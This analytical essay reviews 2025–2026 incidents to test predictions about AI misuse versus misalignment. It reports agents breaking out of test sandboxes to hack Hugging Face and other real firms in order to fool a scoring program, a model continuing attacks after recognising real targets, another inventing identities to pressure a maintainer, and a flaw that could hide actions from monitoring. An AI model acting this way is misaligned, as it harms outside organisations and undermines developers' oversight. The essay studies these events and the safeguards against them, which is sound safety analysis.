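Between September 2025 and November 2026, spies used AI to break into organisations, AI agents broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack, and developers paused some of their work. These events were nowhere near existential in scale, but they allow a first test of the predictions in *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, yieldthought's reply to the Future Fund. It predicted that serious misuse would come well before serious misalignment, that the remedies for misuse would also help with misalignment, and that the harm would slow AI research.

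### People directing AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying operation using its model Claude, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It published the case on 13 November. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that they got into only a small number of their targets. Anthropic said it had high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state was responsible. Nearly all the public facts about the case come from Anthropic's own investigation.

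In October 2026, the security company Straiker described a larger case, in which criminals used agents running on Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* says that the figure counts targets, not confirmed breaches, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them.

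### Agents acting outside their orders

The most serious known case of AI acting outside its instructions happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, and each agent had its own sealed-off virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, a set of 898 hacking puzzles. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and they made up 93 percent of the puzzles that the agents discussed with one another.

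METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program did not have the check the agents were trying to get around.

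The investigators looked only at how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not check how far the breach went or whether OpenAI's remedies work.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The test computers had internet access by mistake, but Claude had been told they had none. Anthropic therefore considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

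That seems fair for the newest of the three models, which stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but less fair for Claude Opus 4.7. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as a real company in all four of its runs, and it carried on each time. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity".

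In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. A faulty setup can't explain this, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift" the model from this attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

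There are many smaller cases. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged breaches, which they traced to misconfigured tests.

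It isn't always clear whether to blame the person or the agent. On 20 October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, for administrators' passwords and confidential test results. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, nobody had told the agents to hack anything, but the researchers had given them an impossible task and repeatedly ordered them never to give up.

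### How long the gap was

Among the most serious cases, misuse came first, as yieldthought predicted, but by less than a year. If smaller cases are included, the order is uncertain. The security company Manifold lists 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the earliest dates from July 2025, two months before Anthropic noticed the spies. But Anthropic also published a report on misuse in August 2025, so small cases of both kinds were already happening that summer.

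The table shows the time from the spying campaign to each of three events. The last two columns apply an invented figure from earlier, a 2 percent chance each month that misuse causes an existential catastrophe, to Beckstead's 15 percent with g at 1.

| First serious misalignment | Gap after the spying campaign | s | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | 10 months | 0.82 | 12.3% |
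| Claude's first breach during a test, April 2026 | 7 months | 0.87 | 13.0% |
| Earliest incident on Manifold's list, July 2025 | None | 1 | 15% |

Even the longest gap lowers the estimate by less than 3 points. Ten months of misuse would bring it down to 5 percent only if the chance of an existential catastrophe were about 10 percent a month, and nothing in the record suggests a risk that high. The dates are closer to what the commenter tailcalled expected, which was that deliberate and accidental catastrophes would become possible at almost the same time.

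The spying campaign and the Hugging Face breach are only stand-ins for more serious problems, and the ten months between these two kinds of hacking do not show how long AI capable of catastrophic misuse will exist before AGI. That period could be much longer if, for example, AI becomes good at helping people make weapons long before it can replace people in most jobs.

The order can also reverse, as it did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had built it for internal research and never released it, so outsiders had no chance to misuse it before it did harm of its own. Misuse can still come first across the industry, because criminals have access to older models.

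Late discoveries could also change the dates. In Manifold's list, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the April breach went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Spies and criminals have even more reason than companies to hide what they do, so early misuse may be missing from the record too.

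### The biology trial

Biological weapons might threaten humanity's survival, whereas hacking a few dozen companies does not. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

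Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, and so against the idea that misuse by amateurs was already a serious filter. It is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, because a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent about four times in five. The trial also doesn't show what AI adds for trained biologists, who are more likely to succeed at making a weapon, or what the much stronger models of late 2026 would add for anyone.

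### Which remedies serve both problems

Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the spying campaign and improved its ability to detect such attacks. After the campaign against banks, it revoked the credential the criminals had used. After the breaches by agents, OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly, restricted internet access and limited access to its models' weights. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

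Anthropic tightened containment and monitoring, set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Both companies also changed their training.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on agents acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts and revoking credentials | Removes known offenders | None on agents in the developer's own tests |
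| Monitoring what models do | Can reveal an attack | Can reveal an attack, if it covers internal work |
| Protecting model weights | Makes theft harder | Makes it harder for an agent to copy them |
| Isolating test computers | Little, since customers work elsewhere | Limits what an agent can reach |
| Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions | May help against some deception | Makes it harder for one agent to recruit another |
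| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | Little, since most crimes are possible | Removes a common reason for cheating |

Monitoring is the measure most likely to serve both purposes. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on records of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The strongest evidence for yieldthought's prediction comes from the protections on publicly released models. Anthropic believes that the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse by customers would have blocked what Claude did in the three breaches. OpenAI found in tests that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

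Those protections did not prevent the breaches because both companies had left them off to measure what the models could do. The share of a developer's work that a safeguard covers can therefore matter more than the safeguard's strength. If a safeguard makes incidents 100 times rarer in 90 percent of runs and is absent from the rest, 10.9 percent of the incidents remain. Making the safeguard another 1,000 times stronger would still leave about 10 percent.

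Measures against misuse have had the same weakness. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

All these safeguards restrict what a model does, whatever its goals, so their success in 2026 is weak evidence about more capable systems that might get around them. In October, METR and Redwood reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the two organisations have not verified the fix.

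Training that changes what a model tries to do might last longer, but the early results are mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that gives a model a hard or impossible task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in the same month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorisation as reliably as the company wanted.

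The record supports a modest version of the prediction, that some tools built against misuse also stop misaligned agents if developers use them everywhere. It can't test the stronger claim that alignment becomes easy after misuse is solved, because nobody has solved misuse. Spies and criminals were still using AI while developers were trying to contain their own agents.

### Pauses and releases

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, and on 31 August it announced that it would resume. OpenAI's pauses went further, since they affected training:

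- In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
- In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It announced this pause on 26 September, the day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

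OpenAI went on releasing models between and after these pauses. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical hacking abilities, and it began releasing the model two days later. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 17 November it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The new model was supposed to be more capable than the one it replaced. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

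The main agreement between the US government and the developers did not legally require anyone to slow down. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. None of the incidents has led to the kind of ban that Cappelen and colleagues hoped an accident might prompt.

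yieldthought's prediction was about harm that people cause deliberately, and these pauses all followed breaches by agents. The companies responded to misuse by cutting off the offenders and improving detection. This makes sense, because a company that finds a criminal among its customers can close the account and carry on, whereas one that can't control its own agents has a reason to stop running them. If that pattern continues, misalignment will slow AI research more than misuse does. A much worse case of misuse could still change this, especially if governments responded to it.

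### What follows for s, g and m

Using small incidents to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe requires assuming how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. Suppose an existential catastrophe is six steps above the Hugging Face breach, with each step ten times as severe as the one before. If each step makes an incident ten times rarer, there will be one existential catastrophe for every million breaches of that size. If each step makes it only three times rarer, there will be one for every 729. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are all near the bottom of this scale, so they can't be used to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. An existential catastrophe might also happen in a completely different way, and then the number of breaches would be almost no help in estimating its chance.

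The totals also overstate the number of independent cases. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face worked on the same test and shared their discoveries, so they count as one event. Anthropic's and Meta's breaches involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. Manifold's list includes only incidents that companies chose to publish or others discovered, and fewer than a quarter of those disclosures fully explain the cause.

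The main evidence about s is that no existential catastrophe happened. Suppose someone thinks the monthly risk from misuse is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent. After the 14 months from September 2025 to November 2026, they should give the lower figure a 57 percent chance instead of 50. That small change is justified only if AI could already have helped people cause such a catastrophe. If it could not, the 14 months are no evidence about what will happen once it can.

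The pauses probably had a tiny effect on g. On Beckstead's timeline, delaying AGI by two months everywhere would lower the chance of AGI by 2070 by about 0.12 percentage points, from 41 to 40.9 percent. At a conditional risk of 15 percent, this would lower the unconditional risk by less than 0.02 points. The actual pauses were shorter or affected only part of one company's work. They would matter more for g if they set a precedent for longer ones, but nobody can yet tell whether they will.

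The incidents are most relevant to m, although they are hard to turn into a number. They show that agents with ordinary goals, such as passing a test, will sometimes attack outsiders to achieve them. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but neither rating is a probability.

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how far m should move. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe given AGI, or hard, with a 30 percent risk, so that m is 17.5 percent. If incidents like those of 2026 were 60 percent likely in the easy case and 90 percent likely in the hard one, seeing them raises the chance that alignment is hard to 60 percent, and m to 20 percent. To raise m to 25 percent, the incidents would have to be four times as likely in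 the hard case as in the easy one. That is hard to believe, because the breaches resulted partly from misconfigured computers and missing safeguards.

The response to a warning could easily outweigh this change. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one we get. In the example, if the response to the incidents removed an eighth of the remaining risk, m would fall from 20 percent back to 17.5 percent. The new monitoring and training might achieve that, or they might achieve much less if companies relax them as competition increases. A forecaster could reasonably raise or lower m because of the events of 2026, depending on how much of the response they expect to last.
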